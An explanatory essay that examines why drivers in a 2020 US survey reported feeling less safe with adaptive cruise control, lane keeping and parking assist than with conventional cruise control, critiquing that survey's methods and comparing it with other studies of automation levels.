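# Why drivers may feel less safe with advanced driver assistance than with cruise control, and whether design or training is the cause

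## Driver assistance, the levels of automation and what "feeling safe" means

Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) are features that help a person drive a car. Some only warn the driver, for example with a chime when the car drifts over a lane line. Others intervene briefly, for example by braking hard before a collision, and others take over part of the driving for as long as the driver leaves them on. The best known of these sustained features are adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a chosen speed but slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Conventional cruise control holds a set speed and does not react to other vehicles. ADAS features spread quickly, and AAA (2019), the US motoring organization, found that 92.7 percent of new models available in the United States in May 2018 offered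 at least one.

*Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, by Le Page, Millar and colleagues, reports on an online survey of 1,018 US vehicle owners in June 2020. Among owners whose cars had adaptive cruise control (ACC), 30.4 percent said that it compromised their safety most or all of the time they used it, compared with 16.5 percent for conventional cruise control. The shares for lane keeping and parking assist were higher still. Le Page and colleagues concluded that the cause was a problem with system design, driver training, or both. The result seems strange, since ACC does everything that conventional cruise control does and also brakes for slower traffic. Explaining it requires knowing what each feature leaves for the driver to do and what people mean when they say they feel safe or unsafe.

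### The levels, and one motorway trip

Researchers and regulators, including the US road safety regulator NHTSA, usually sort these features by the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. A feature's level depends on which parts of driving it performs continuously, and on who must act when it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

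| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over at a failure or limit | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited conditions |
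| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could go |

Conventional cruise control, which is Level 0 on the scale of driving automation, holds a set speed and does not respond to anything outside the car. If a driver sets it to 110 km/h on a motorway and comes up behind a truck doing 90, the car closes on the truck until the driver brakes. The driver still steers, judges every gap and watches the road, and only avoids having to hold down the accelerator.

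With ACC the same car slows behind the truck and keeps the gap that the driver has chosen. Some versions can also stop and set off again, according to *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a list of common feature names from AAA and other organizations. ACC on its own is Level 1. The driver still steers and watches the road, but now also has to monitor what the feature does and correct it when it does the wrong thing, which SAE calls supervising. In SAE's example, ACC fails to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in a curve, and the driver has to notice and brake. A driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

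Switching on lane centering as well brings the car to Level 2. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as an example. The driver now has little steering or pedal work to do but must still watch the road constantly, because the system can recognize and respond to only some of what happens there. The driver must also be ready to take over immediately. For example, if a faulty camera can no longer find the lane markings, lane centering displays a message and switches off, leaving the driver to steer at once.

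Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes one that will run on approved highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) and can change lanes, overtake slower vehicles, merge and take exits. DeMattia likens it to General Motors' Super Cruise, which the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists among the features that a driver must constantly supervise. The car does far more than in the previous stage of the trip, but it is still at Level 2, and the driver is still the only one responsible for watching the road. Carmakers add driver monitoring and attention alerts to keep drivers watching, and Mueller notes that some of these work better than others.

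From March 2024, buyers of the BMW 7 Series could pay 6,000 euros for Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 option that drove the car at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) told customers that they could take their hands off the wheel and temporarily turn their attention elsewhere. At Level 3, the car's sensors and software monitor the road, but the driver must stay awake and available to take over. When the system nears its limits, it issues a request to intervene, and SAE's definition requires it to keep driving for at least several seconds while the driver gets ready.

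BMW sold a Level 2 motorway assistant in the same car, as Koenig announced for the company in *Road to autonomous driving*. A driver could therefore switch during one journey between having to watch the road and not having to. This is why SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, whatever else the car can do.

Few people have used this last stage, Level 3. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW had dropped the option from the 2026 version of the 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, and that Mercedes had removed its own Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class. InsideEVs noted that in the United States, Drive Pilot had worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph, by day and in good weather. Volkswagen began testing Level 3 on public roads in Hefei in October 2026 and wants to have it ready by 2027, according to People's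 Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). Nearly all ordinary motorists who are asked in surveys how safe Level 3 is are therefore guessing, because they have never used it.

### Where the levels mislead

Conventional cruise control automates speed, but SAE classes it as "no driving automation" because driving automation must keep working through external events, such as a slower vehicle ahead, and conventional cruise control does not respond to them. A comparison between ACC and conventional cruise control is therefore formally one between Level 1 and Level 0. In both cases a machine controlled the speed and the difference was whether it reacted to traffic, so the levels wrongly suggest that drivers compared automation with driving by hand.

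SAE International defines the levels as categories, so Level 4 is no "better" than Level 2, though people tend to read the numbers as grades. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the driver, not on a measurement. ACC is Level 1 whether it brakes late and hard or early and gently, so two owners of Level 1 cars may have quite different reasons to feel at ease or on edge.

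Lane features are the hardest to classify. Lane keeping assistance briefly corrects the steering when the car is about to drift out of its lane, while lane centering steers all the time. SAE International's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) puts lane keeping assistance at Level 0 because its correction is momentary, and lane centering used alone at Level 1. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* describes the two features similarly but gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1. Le Page and colleagues also classed lane keeping assist as Level 1, and as Level 2 when combined with ACC. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, likewise describe Level 2 as ACC plus lane keeping assistance.

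Marketing adds to the confusion. AAA examined 34 brands sold in the United States and found 20 names for ACC and 19 for lane keeping assistance. Four consumer and safety organizations agreed on common terms, which Insurance Journal (2019) printed seven months before the US survey. That list included ACC and lane keeping assistance but had no separate entry for lane centering until the 2022 revision. Even so, the National Academies found the name "Lane Tracing Assist" used for lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance, lane centering and the full Level 2 combination.

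A researcher who asks owners about "lane keeping" therefore cannot tell whether an answer concerns an occasional tug at the wheel or a car that steers for an hour. Le Page and colleagues gave respondents no descriptions, to avoid influencing them, and acknowledge that some may have been thinking of simple warnings and sensors. "Parking assist" is ambiguous in the same way. In SAE's scheme, a feature that steers into the space while the driver works the pedals is Level 1, and one that also accelerates and brakes is Level 2, but an owner may well use the term for a sensor that beeps.

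### Feeling safe, trusting the car and being safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels when using a system. Nordhoff and colleagues collected several published definitions, some of which stress feeling relaxed and comfortable and others a belief about one's own well-being. The feeling varies widely between people and with past experience, and even a display's appearance can affect it. Measured safety is the recorded rate at which cars with a feature crash or injure someone, compared with similar cars without it.

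Trust is the expectation that a system will do its job when the driver depends on it, and it can differ between functions in the same car. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Level 2 users whom Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed gave an average of 4.41 for trusting the car to keep its speed and distance, but 3.89 for trusting it to stay centered in the lane. Trust and perceived safety usually rise and fall together, and the link between them in the same survey was strong (a standardized coefficient of 0.69, where 1 would be a nearly perfect match). They are still separate, since a driver who expects little of lane centering may feel perfectly safe because they always keep their hands on the wheel. Some researchers treat trust as the source of felt safety, whereas Nordhoff and colleagues modeled felt safety as the source of trust. A questionnaire that people fill in once cannot show which comes first.

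Acceptance is the willingness to have and use a system. Researchers measure it by asking people about their intentions or by checking whether the system is switched on. Drivers may not accept a system even if it measurably improves safety. Mueller reports that lane departure warning has reduced several kinds of police-reported crashes, yet among cars at dealerships in 2023 that had the warning without any steering or braking intervention, only 57 percent had it switched on.

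Drivers using Level 2 systems, which partially automate driving, can feel safer than they are. An IIHS study found that regular users often had a false sense of security about what the technology could do. Another IIHS study, using police-reported crashes, found no advantage for cars with partial automation over cars from the same makers that had only crash avoidance features.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Nordhoff and colleagues asked Level 2 users whether they felt safe most of the time, while Le Page and colleagues asked owners how often a feature had compromised their safety. Both can be called perceived safety, but the first measures an overall feeling and the second the frequency of bad moments. A driver whose ACC brakes for no visible reason once a month might answer "yes" to the first and "rarely" to the second without contradiction.

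How safe a driver feels also depends on the driver's mental model of the system, which is a working idea of what it does, when it fails and what is left for the driver. Mental models can be badly wrong. In a Dutch study by Tsapi, cited by Le Page and colleagues, more than half of the learner drivers confused ACC with conventional cruise control. This confusion is dangerous if the car has only conventional cruise control, because the driver will wait for braking that never comes. A driver who makes the opposite mistake will be startled when the car slows down by itself, which is merely unpleasant.

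Calibration is the match between a driver's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as relying on the system where it does not work, and too little leads to disuse, when a useful feature stays off. A driver with well-calibrated trust can still feel uneasy in some situations, such as when using ACC in sharp curves. If that driver reported in a survey that ACC sometimes felt unsafe, better training or more practice should not change the answer, but a better ACC might.

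Mode confusion is being wrong about which automated functions the car has or which are active. A typical case would be a Level 2 car in which lane centering has switched off because the road markings are worn away, while ACC stays on. The car holds its speed and feels much as it did before, but nobody is steering. Drivers' own reports are poor evidence about mode confusion. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 89 percent of Level 2 users agreed that they always knew when their car was in partially automated mode, but a driver who was mistaken about the mode would have agreed too.

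## The 2020 survey that found the gap

Le Page and colleagues asked drivers about their own experience with driver assistance because crash data were scarce. They had found very little research on whether cars with ACC or lane keeping assist are safer than cars that people drive unaided. As far as they knew, nobody had surveyed a national US sample about how safe people feel with features that take over steering or speed. They ran the survey jointly with the Korea Transport Institute, and the Open Roboethics Institute's *ORI-KOTI 2020 public opinion poll data* links to the full questionnaire and the data files. The paper's registration number dates from 2019, before the survey, because the results appear in a later version from September 2021.

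SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, recruited the respondents from people who answer its questionnaires for charity and a chance to win a prize. The 1,018 vehicle owners (536 women and 482 men) matched the US census in gender and age, and 68.4 percent had been driving for more than ten years. They answered 22 multiple-choice questions in about ten minutes.

### The question and the answers

Respondents said whether the car they drove most often had cruise control, ACC, lane keeping and parking assist. For each feature they had, they said how often they turned it on and how often they felt it compromised their safety. On the safety question, 1 meant "never", 2 "rarely", 3 "most of the time when I use the feature" and 4 "every time I use the feature". Le Page and colleagues left "I don't know" answers out of the averages. They call the result "Perceived Safety", but a higher score means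 drivers felt unsafe more often.

The scale has no "sometimes" option, so a driver whose ACC does something alarming on one trip in four has to choose between "rarely" and "most of the time". Two drivers with the same experience could easily choose differently.

| Feature | Say their car has it | Don't know if it does | Turn it on most or all of the time | Felt it compromised their safety most or all of the time | Mean safety score (1 to 4, higher is worse) |
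|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 89.3% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 16.5% | 1.82 |
| ACC | 28.5% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 30.4% | 2.07 |
| Lane keeping | 25.0% | 8.9% | 71.2% | 37.0% | 2.18 |
| Parking assist | 20.3% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 2.24 |

The means in the table combine the separate figures for men and women. In the abstract, Le Page and colleagues write that at least 40 percent of drivers often feel that ADAS compromises their safety, but only parking assist reaches that figure. Pooling the answers for ACC, lane keeping and parking assist gives about 35 percent.

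About the same share of owners said they "never" felt unsafe with each of the four features, so the newer features did not make many more people feel unsafe at least once. The features differed in how often owners felt unsafe. Among cruise control owners, 41.1 percent said "rarely" and 16.5 percent said most or all of the time. Among parking assist owners, the figures were 21.1 and 40.7 percent.

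### How large the gap is

Le Page and colleagues compared the four features with an analysis of variance, which measures the differences between the groups' averages against the spread of answers within each group. The result was F(3, 1575) = 18.79. If drivers felt equally safe with all four features, a value that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. With more than 1,500 answers, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference has to be calculated separately.

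One measure of size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that goes with the feature once gender is set aside:

η²p = (3 × 18.79) / (3 × 18.79 + 1575) ≈ 0.035

The feature a person was rating therefore accounts for about 3.5 percent of the variation in the answers. The rest comes from other sources, including careless answers and differences between drivers, cars and roads.

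Another measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Cruise control and lane keeping differ by 0.35 of a point and the pooled standard deviation is 0.86, so d is about 0.4. Against cruise control, d is about 0.3 for ACC and 0.5 for parking assist. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8, but warns that they are arbitrary. He also describes a more intuitive figure, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. This is about 61 percent for a lane keeping owner against a cruise control owner and about 58 percent for an ACC owner, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

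The gap in the data is real but modest, and the two groups' answers overlap heavily. But Lakens points out that small effects can have large consequences, and three in ten ACC owners is a lot of people to regularly feel unsafe with something that carmakers sell as help.

Those percentages are based on only about 89 owners of ACC, 95 of lane keeping and 85 of parking assist. If the respondents were a random sample, the 13.9-point gap between ACC and cruise control would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6.6-point gap between ACC and lane keeping would have a margin of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. The survey shows a difference between cruise control and the three newer features, but its sample is too small to rank those three reliably.

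Men and women gave nearly the same answers about safety, although men used cruise control more. Some of the gender results that Le Page and colleagues report are inconsistent. Women's average safety score for parking assist is 1.64 in their text but 2.16 in their table. They report a value of 0.12 for Pillai's trace, the statistic behind their combined test of use and safety, but the F value reported with it corresponds to about 0.012. They also attribute the small effect to unequal group sizes, which make an effect harder to detect but do not make it small. These problems don't change the gap between cruise control and the other systems, but they are a reason to check the raw data before relying on the finer results.

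### Which features people had in mind

The survey did not describe the features to respondents, and their answers about use suggest that many were thinking of something simple. Of those who said they had parking assist, 63.2 percent turned it on most or all of the time when they drove. Such frequent use fits a sensor that beeps whenever the car reverses better than a system that steers the car into a space.

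Le Page and colleagues compare their figures with those from a Dutch survey that, unlike theirs, described the features, for example with "The car parks itself". Use of lane keeping and parking assist was lower in the Dutch survey. They suggest that the missing descriptions in their own survey may explain part of the difference, along with default settings, since some cars turn on their lane features automatically.

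In the survey, 35.8 percent of respondents did not know whether their car had ACC. Some who said their car had a feature were probably wrong too. In June 2020, 25.0 percent of respondents said their car had lane keeping, which is more than the estimated share of registered vehicles with lane departure warning. The estimates come from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a US nonprofit that collects insurance data. Its *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) puts the share at 11 percent for 2019, counting cars that only warn as well as cars that steer. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022) puts it at 20 percent for 2021.

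The institute gives no figure for ACC alone, but it estimates that 13 percent of vehicles in 2019 and 23 percent in 2021 had some form of front crash prevention, which like ACC depends on detecting the vehicle ahead. In the survey, 28.5 percent of respondents said they had ACC. People's main cars are probably newer than the average registered vehicle, so the comparison exaggerates how many respondents were mistaken, but the age difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

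Such mistakes could push the ACC score in either direction. A driver who mistakes ordinary cruise control for ACC has good reason to report that "ACC" compromised their safety, and that answer would count against ACC even though the car doesn't have it. A driver who makes the same mistake but always brakes in time might rate the supposed ACC as perfectly safe, which would shrink the gap.

### Who gave the answers

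The analysis of variance assumes that the four groups contain different people, but a person who owned all four features was counted in every group. The 1,583 sets of answers came from at most 1,018 people, so at least 565 sets came from someone already counted in another group.

At least 626 of the 919 cruise control owners did not report having ACC, so the 16.5 percent figure for cruise control mostly describes people without the newer feature. ACC owners may differ from them in age, income, trip length or attitude to technology, any of which might affect how often they feel unsafe in a car. A better comparison would use only the people who have both features. If they gave the two similar scores, much of the gap would come from who owns ACC. Checking this would require the data files, since the published averages don't separate out these people.

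Even that comparison would have a weakness, because in many cars with ACC the same buttons operate both ACC and cruise control. An owner who ticked both may have been rating one system twice.

Careless answers are another concern with a sample of this kind. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* found that volunteers from opt-in survey panels gave bogus data more often than people recruited through random sampling of home addresses. Some bogus respondents gave positive answers to every question. Pew has also warned that such respondents can cause large errors on questions about rare attitudes and behavior. Someone who claims to have every feature and ticks the same box throughout is one of 919 respondents for cruise control but one of 209 for parking assist, so a few such people would raise the figures most for the rarest feature. The shares in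 the 2020 survey do rise in order from the most common feature to the rarest.

Based on the published percentages, averages and standard deviations, about 32 people chose "every time" for cruise control, 23 for ACC, 29 for lane keeping and 29 for parking assist. These numbers are surprisingly similar for groups that differ more than fourfold in size. Some of the same people may have chosen "every time" for every feature, perhaps because they thought the question was how often they felt safe. Removing all the "every time" answers lowers the share for cruise control to about 13 percent and the share for ACC to about 24 percent, so most of the gap remains. For careless answers to explain the whole ACC gap, about 66 people, or 6.5 percent of the sample, would have had to claim both features and choose one of the top two answers for each, which is possible but would take a lot of carelessness.

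Although all respondents had reported owning a vehicle, 2.4 percent said they had never driven. Le Page and colleagues suggest that these people mostly ride as passengers, as 8.1 percent of respondents did in a German survey by Brell and colleagues.

The features that respondents used more also tended to be the ones they said compromised their safety more often. Lane keeping and parking assist were highest on both counts and cruise control lowest. More use alone should not produce this pattern, because respondents were asked how often a feature felt unsafe when in use, so even a daily user could answer "never". The pattern would make sense if cars turn some features on by default, even for drivers who dislike them. It would also arise if people carried their answer over from one question to the next, since the question about use offered almost the same four choices.

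Le Page and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier findings by Brell and colleagues in Germany and Lijarcio and colleagues in Spain. They consider their own figures a better guide because they asked owners directly about their experience of each feature.

### Knowledge, training and the authors' conclusion

The survey also asked respondents to rate their knowledge of the ADAS in their cars, and 35.0 percent chose "considerable" or "expert", 34.9 percent "some", and 30.1 percent little or none. The most common sources of knowledge were trying the features out (37.9 percent) and reading the manual (37.4 percent), followed by the dealership (27.8 percent) and a website (18.5 percent). Only 7.7 percent had taken a driving course that covered the features, and 5.8 percent had learned about them at a department of motor vehicles. Respondents could choose several sources, and 26.7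 percent answered "not applicable". Among the rest, about half had learned by trying the features and about one in ten from a course.

Le Page and colleagues found no clear correlation between how much drivers thought they knew and how often they felt that a feature compromised their safety. Women consistently rated their knowledge lower than men did, yet felt unsafe about as often. If ignorance made drivers feel unsafe, those who knew more should have reported feeling unsafe less often.

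This is the survey's most direct evidence on the cause of the gap, and it does not favor training as the explanation, but it is weak. People judge their own knowledge poorly, and a driver who wrongly believes that ACC can stop for anything may well claim to be an expert. Each respondent also gave one rating for all the features together, which can hide a good understanding of parking assist and a poor one of ACC. Knowledge could make drivers feel safer by sparing them some surprises, and less safe by teaching them about dangers they had never considered. The results section gives no correlation coefficient, so a weak link might exist.

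Even so, Le Page and colleagues mostly emphasize training. They argue that if drivers feel unsafe, the lack of training and of any licensing test for these features could be the reason. They base this on the driver's changed role rather than on the correlation. Using ADAS makes a driver partly a supervisor, which is a new job, and they knew of no formal training or licensing requirement for it anywhere. Dealers had instructed 33.4 percent of respondents, but Le Page and colleagues do not think this fills the gap, because salespeople neither prepare customers for a test nor check that they can use the system, and a short demonstration may give a buyer a false sense of security.

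Three of the same researchers develop this argument in a legal paper. Szilagyi, Millar and colleagues (2021) write in *Driving Into the Loop* that licensing rules still assume a driver in full control of the car, while ADAS requires that person to drive and monitor complex systems at the same time. The systems also behave differently between manufacturers, so experience with one car may not prepare a driver well for another.

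These are good reasons to teach people to supervise their cars, even if every driver already felt safe. But the survey could not show whether training would make drivers feel safer, because it did not compare people who had taken a course with similar people who had not. Only 7.7 percent had taken one, so there would have been few to compare.

The survey is also poorly suited to testing the other explanation, system design. Le Page and colleagues did not record the makes of the cars, so owners of good and bad versions of ACC are in the same group. If design were the cause, some makes should score much worse than others, and these data cannot show whether they do. The researchers still want regulators to make manufacturers publish clear information about what their systems cannot do, and they think that differences between manufacturers' versions of a feature may add to drivers' confusion.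 They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of safety-critical events on the road. One event in five happened with ADAS switched on, and in 57 percent of those the driver was misusing it, for example with hands off the wheel. In 13 percent of the events, the system neither reacted nor gave a warning.

Le Page and colleagues blame design, training or both. They also call the industry's move toward more complex features "unsustainable" and treat the answers as strong evidence that ADAS does not straightforwardly improve safety. The data don't support that last claim, because the survey measured how safe drivers felt, not how often they crashed. Blaming only design or training also leaves out the possibility that part of the gap comes from the survey itself, because some drivers were wrong about which features they owned, owners differed from one another, or some answers were careless. Le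 Page and colleagues call for more research, including data recorded in everyday driving, and note that they did not design the survey to focus on perceived safety alone.

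## How felt safety changes from level to level in other surveys

Most other surveys of these features leave out conventional cruise control, so they cannot repeat Le Page and colleagues' comparison. They can still show whether drivers feel differently about ACC and lane keeping, and whether people feel less safe as a car takes over more of the driving. The answers depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked, because owners have driven with the feature they are judging, while members of the public asked about "Level 4" usually have only a short description to go on.

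### Owners prefer ACC to lane keeping

MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) contains the largest of these owner surveys. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, commissioned the study, which the German engineering company carried out with Kempten University of Applied Sciences. National clubs sent out an online questionnaire and received 13,374 responses, 92 percent of them from Germany, Austria and Denmark. Drivers rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5.

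| | ACC | Lane keeping assist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Mean trust | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| Actively switch it off | 12.8% | 30.7% |
| Would recommend it | 86% | about 60% |
| Give unpleasant interventions as a reason for switching it off | 41.3% | 54.4% |

Satisfaction, which measures felt safety only indirectly, was higher for ACC than for lane keeping in every country. When MdynamiX asked drivers what needed improving, 45.2 percent chose the precision of lane keeping and 33.0 percent chose the precision of ACC. Fewer chose "sense of security", 13.3 percent for lane keeping and 10.6 percent for ACC.

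How drivers felt about lane keeping also depended on the type of road. MdynamiX subtracted the percentage of drivers who gave a 1 or 2 from the percentage who gave the top score. For lane keeping, the result was −7.5 on motorways and −24 on country roads. The feature and its SAE level were the same on both, so a single score per level hides a large difference.

The respondents were frequent drivers with a strong interest in technology, and most were men. Women rated their trust in ACC at 3.30 on average, and men rated it at 3.81. The overall average was 3.76, so roughly nine in ten respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, average trust would be about 3.56 for ACC and 2.70 for lane keeping. Both scores would be lower, but the gap between them would shrink only slightly.

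Owners in the United States gave a similar ranking more than ten years earlier. Eichelberger and McCartt (2016) interviewed 183 Toyota owners by telephone in the summer of 2013 for *Toyota drivers' experiences with Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Pre-Collision System, and Lane-Keeping*. About nine in ten wanted ACC on their next car, and 71 percent wanted lane departure warning and prevention. The Level 2 users whom Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed also trusted the car more with speed and distance than with staying in the lane.

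The 2020 US survey had too few owners to show whether lane keeping really felt less safe than ACC. The difference is probably real, though, because lane keeping also did worse than ACC in three other surveys that used different measures. Those surveys included no comparison of ACC with conventional cruise control, so they can't show whether ACC feels less safe.

McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed US owners for *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* and avoided some of the weaknesses of the 2020 survey. They chose 94 versions of 2016 and 2017 models that had at least three assistance features as standard, and wrote to 10,000 registered owners, so they knew what was in each car. They also described each feature, and told owners that ACC "is not the same as 'normal' cruise control". Most of the 1,212 eligible owners who completed the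 survey trusted the features, found them helpful and wanted them again.

These results are much more positive than the finding that three in ten ACC owners regularly feel unsafe. But only about 13 percent of the people who received a letter responded, and their median age was 59. All of them had a recent model with several features, and people who choose such cars may like the technology more than most. McDonald and colleagues also asked owners whether they agreed that a feature "makes me feel safer", and an owner could agree even if the feature sometimes alarms them.

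Le Page and colleagues wrote that two European surveys agreed with theirs. One is *Availability, Demand, Perceived Constraints and Disuse of ADAS Technologies in Spain* (Lijarcio, Useche and colleagues, 2019). Interviewers described 28 features to 1,207 Spanish drivers and asked which ones they had and used. Among drivers who left a feature unused, the most common reason for ACC was that it was useless or unnecessary (41 percent). For lane keeping it was a lack of trust (34.2 percent), and for automatic parking it was distraction (33.3 percent).

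These answers fit the idea that drivers are warier of a car that steers than of one that controls its speed, but they are weak evidence for it. Only 7.1 percent of the drivers, about 86 people, had lane keeping, and only those who did not use it gave a reason. Among drivers who did not use their rear-view camera, 32.7 percent said they did not trust it, nearly the same share as for lane keeping, although a camera does not control the car. Lijarcio and colleagues did not ask how safe drivers felt while using a feature. Drivers rated all 28 features as useful, with averages between 7.5 and 8.9 out of 10.

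### Levels that people have to imagine

The other European survey, *sCARy! Risk Perceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Brell, Philipsen and Ziefle, 2019), had 516 people in Germany rate the risk of three kinds of driving: conventional, autonomous, and connected, in which cars exchange data. Respondents saw conventional driving as the least risky. Those with more experience of driver assistance saw less risk in the newer kinds, except in how the cars would handle their data. The survey is evidence of general wariness of automation but, like the Spanish one, cannot show whether ACC feels less safe than conventional cruise control.

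For *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Hewitt, Politis and colleagues recruited US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 187 people. Each person read about six hypothetical cars, one for each SAE level but without the level's name, and answered the same 26 questions about each. The perceived safety score came from three of these questions, which covered whether using the car would be dangerous, whether the person would feel safe and whether they would trust it.

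| Step | Main change in the description | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 to 1 | Adds cruise control that can match the speed of the vehicle ahead | No significant change |
| Level 1 to 2 | Adds steering and lane changes on highways; driver may have to retake control with little or no warning | Fell |
| Level 2 to 3 | Car recognizes situations it cannot handle and gives a few seconds' notice | Fell |
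| Level 3 to 4 | Car no longer relies on the driver while on the highway | No significant change |
| Level 4 to 5 | Car drives everywhere and has no steering or speed controls | Fell |

Each of the three falls was statistically significant, although Hewitt and colleagues describe the effects of automation as modest. Ratings stayed broadly positive even for the most automated cars. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, from Level 0 up, which may have encouraged them to rate each new car a little lower than the last.

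The step from Level 0 to Level 1 is the closest to the 2020 comparison, since the Level 1 car had ACC. But the Level 0 car had no automation, so people were comparing ACC with driving by hand. Perceived safety did not change significantly at this step, but anxiety, which Hewitt and colleagues measured separately, rose. That rise is at most a hint that ACC makes people uneasy.

An older survey found a similar preference for less automation. In *Towards Autonomous Cars*, Rödel, Stadler and colleagues (2014) asked 336 people about the five levels of automation that NHTSA used at the time. Acceptance and expected user experience were highest for the levels already on sale, while perceived control and fun fell steadily as automation increased. The survey measured trust but not felt safety. Lower perceived control does not necessarily mean lower felt safety, since train passengers have no control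 over the train and may feel perfectly safe.

The most recent evidence, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), looks quite different. It comes from a yearly survey whose sample represents the US population aged 16 and over. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels, then rated how well they understood them. The trend analysis uses about 2,000 drivers a year and excludes people without a valid license and those who reported little or no understanding.

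Since 2021 the foundation has asked these drivers which level they would "personally feel safest having" in a car they use regularly. Levels 2 and 3 were the most common choices, and Level 5 was the least common. The share choosing Level 2 rose significantly between 2021 and 2025, and the share choosing Level 4 fell relative to Level 0. Drivers also trusted Level 2 more than the higher levels to avoid a crash. Trust in Level 2 grew over the years, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 declined.

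The foundation also asked about specific worries, and malfunction was the most common at every level from 2 to 5. In 2025, 47.2 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction at Level 2, and 80.6 percent at Level 5. Only 24.9 percent were that concerned about being confused over how and when to use Level 2, the lowest figure on the list. But the foundation had excluded people who said they did not understand automation, who are the most likely to worry about being confused.

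Between 2019 and 2025, drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of riding in a fully automated taxi but more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. The foundation suggests that news reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes may have put people off, but it did not test this.

In these data, comparing Level 2 with Level 0 is not the same as comparing it with conventional cruise control. The foundation defined Level 0 as a car that "can only provide warnings and momentary assistance", and conventional cruise control does neither. The foundation's definition of Level 1, a car that can control either steering or acceleration and deceleration, sounds like a better match, so a driver with ordinary cruise control might choose Level 1, even though SAE puts that feature at Level 0.

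### Why the results have different shapes

Perceived safety falls as automation increases in the survey by Hewitt and colleagues, while the foundation's results peak in the middle. This is partly because Hewitt and colleagues had people rate every level, whereas the foundation had them choose one. The same opinions can produce both patterns. Suppose ten drivers use a scale of 1 to 7 to rate how safe they would feel at each of four levels.

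| Drivers | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who like Level 2 best | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Three who prefer to drive by hand | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Three who like Level 3 best | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| **Average rating** | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| **Number who would choose it as safest** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The average is highest for Level 1 and then falls, much as it does for Hewitt and colleagues. But nobody would choose Level 1 as safest, and Level 2 is chosen most often, as it is in the foundation's more recent data. Level 1 is everyone's acceptable second choice, and a question that allows only one answer does not record second choices. The foundation's percentages are the shares of drivers who put each level first, although the foundation describes them as the shares who see each level as safe. A level with a low percentage may therefore still feel safe to most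 people.

The surveys also described Level 2 differently. Hewitt and colleagues warned people that a Level 2 car might hand back control "with little or no warning in emergency situations". The foundation defined Level 2 as requiring the driver to remain "in control of the vehicle at all times". Both descriptions are fair, but the first emphasizes emergencies and the second emphasizes the driver's authority. This difference in wording may partly explain the fall in felt safety at Level 2 in one survey and the peak in the other.

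Even people who understand Level 2 correctly may have different systems in mind. *Consumer Comfort With Autonomous Tech Trails Automaker Advances*, Geiger's article for Cars.com, reports on an IIHS survey of more than 1,000 US drivers. Many said hands-free lane centering would make driving safer and more comfortable, but hands-free systems also made many nervous. Drivers overwhelmingly preferred automated lane changes they started themselves. In a Level 2 system, either the driver or the car can start the lane change, so a question about "Level 2" combines versions that people feel quite differently about.

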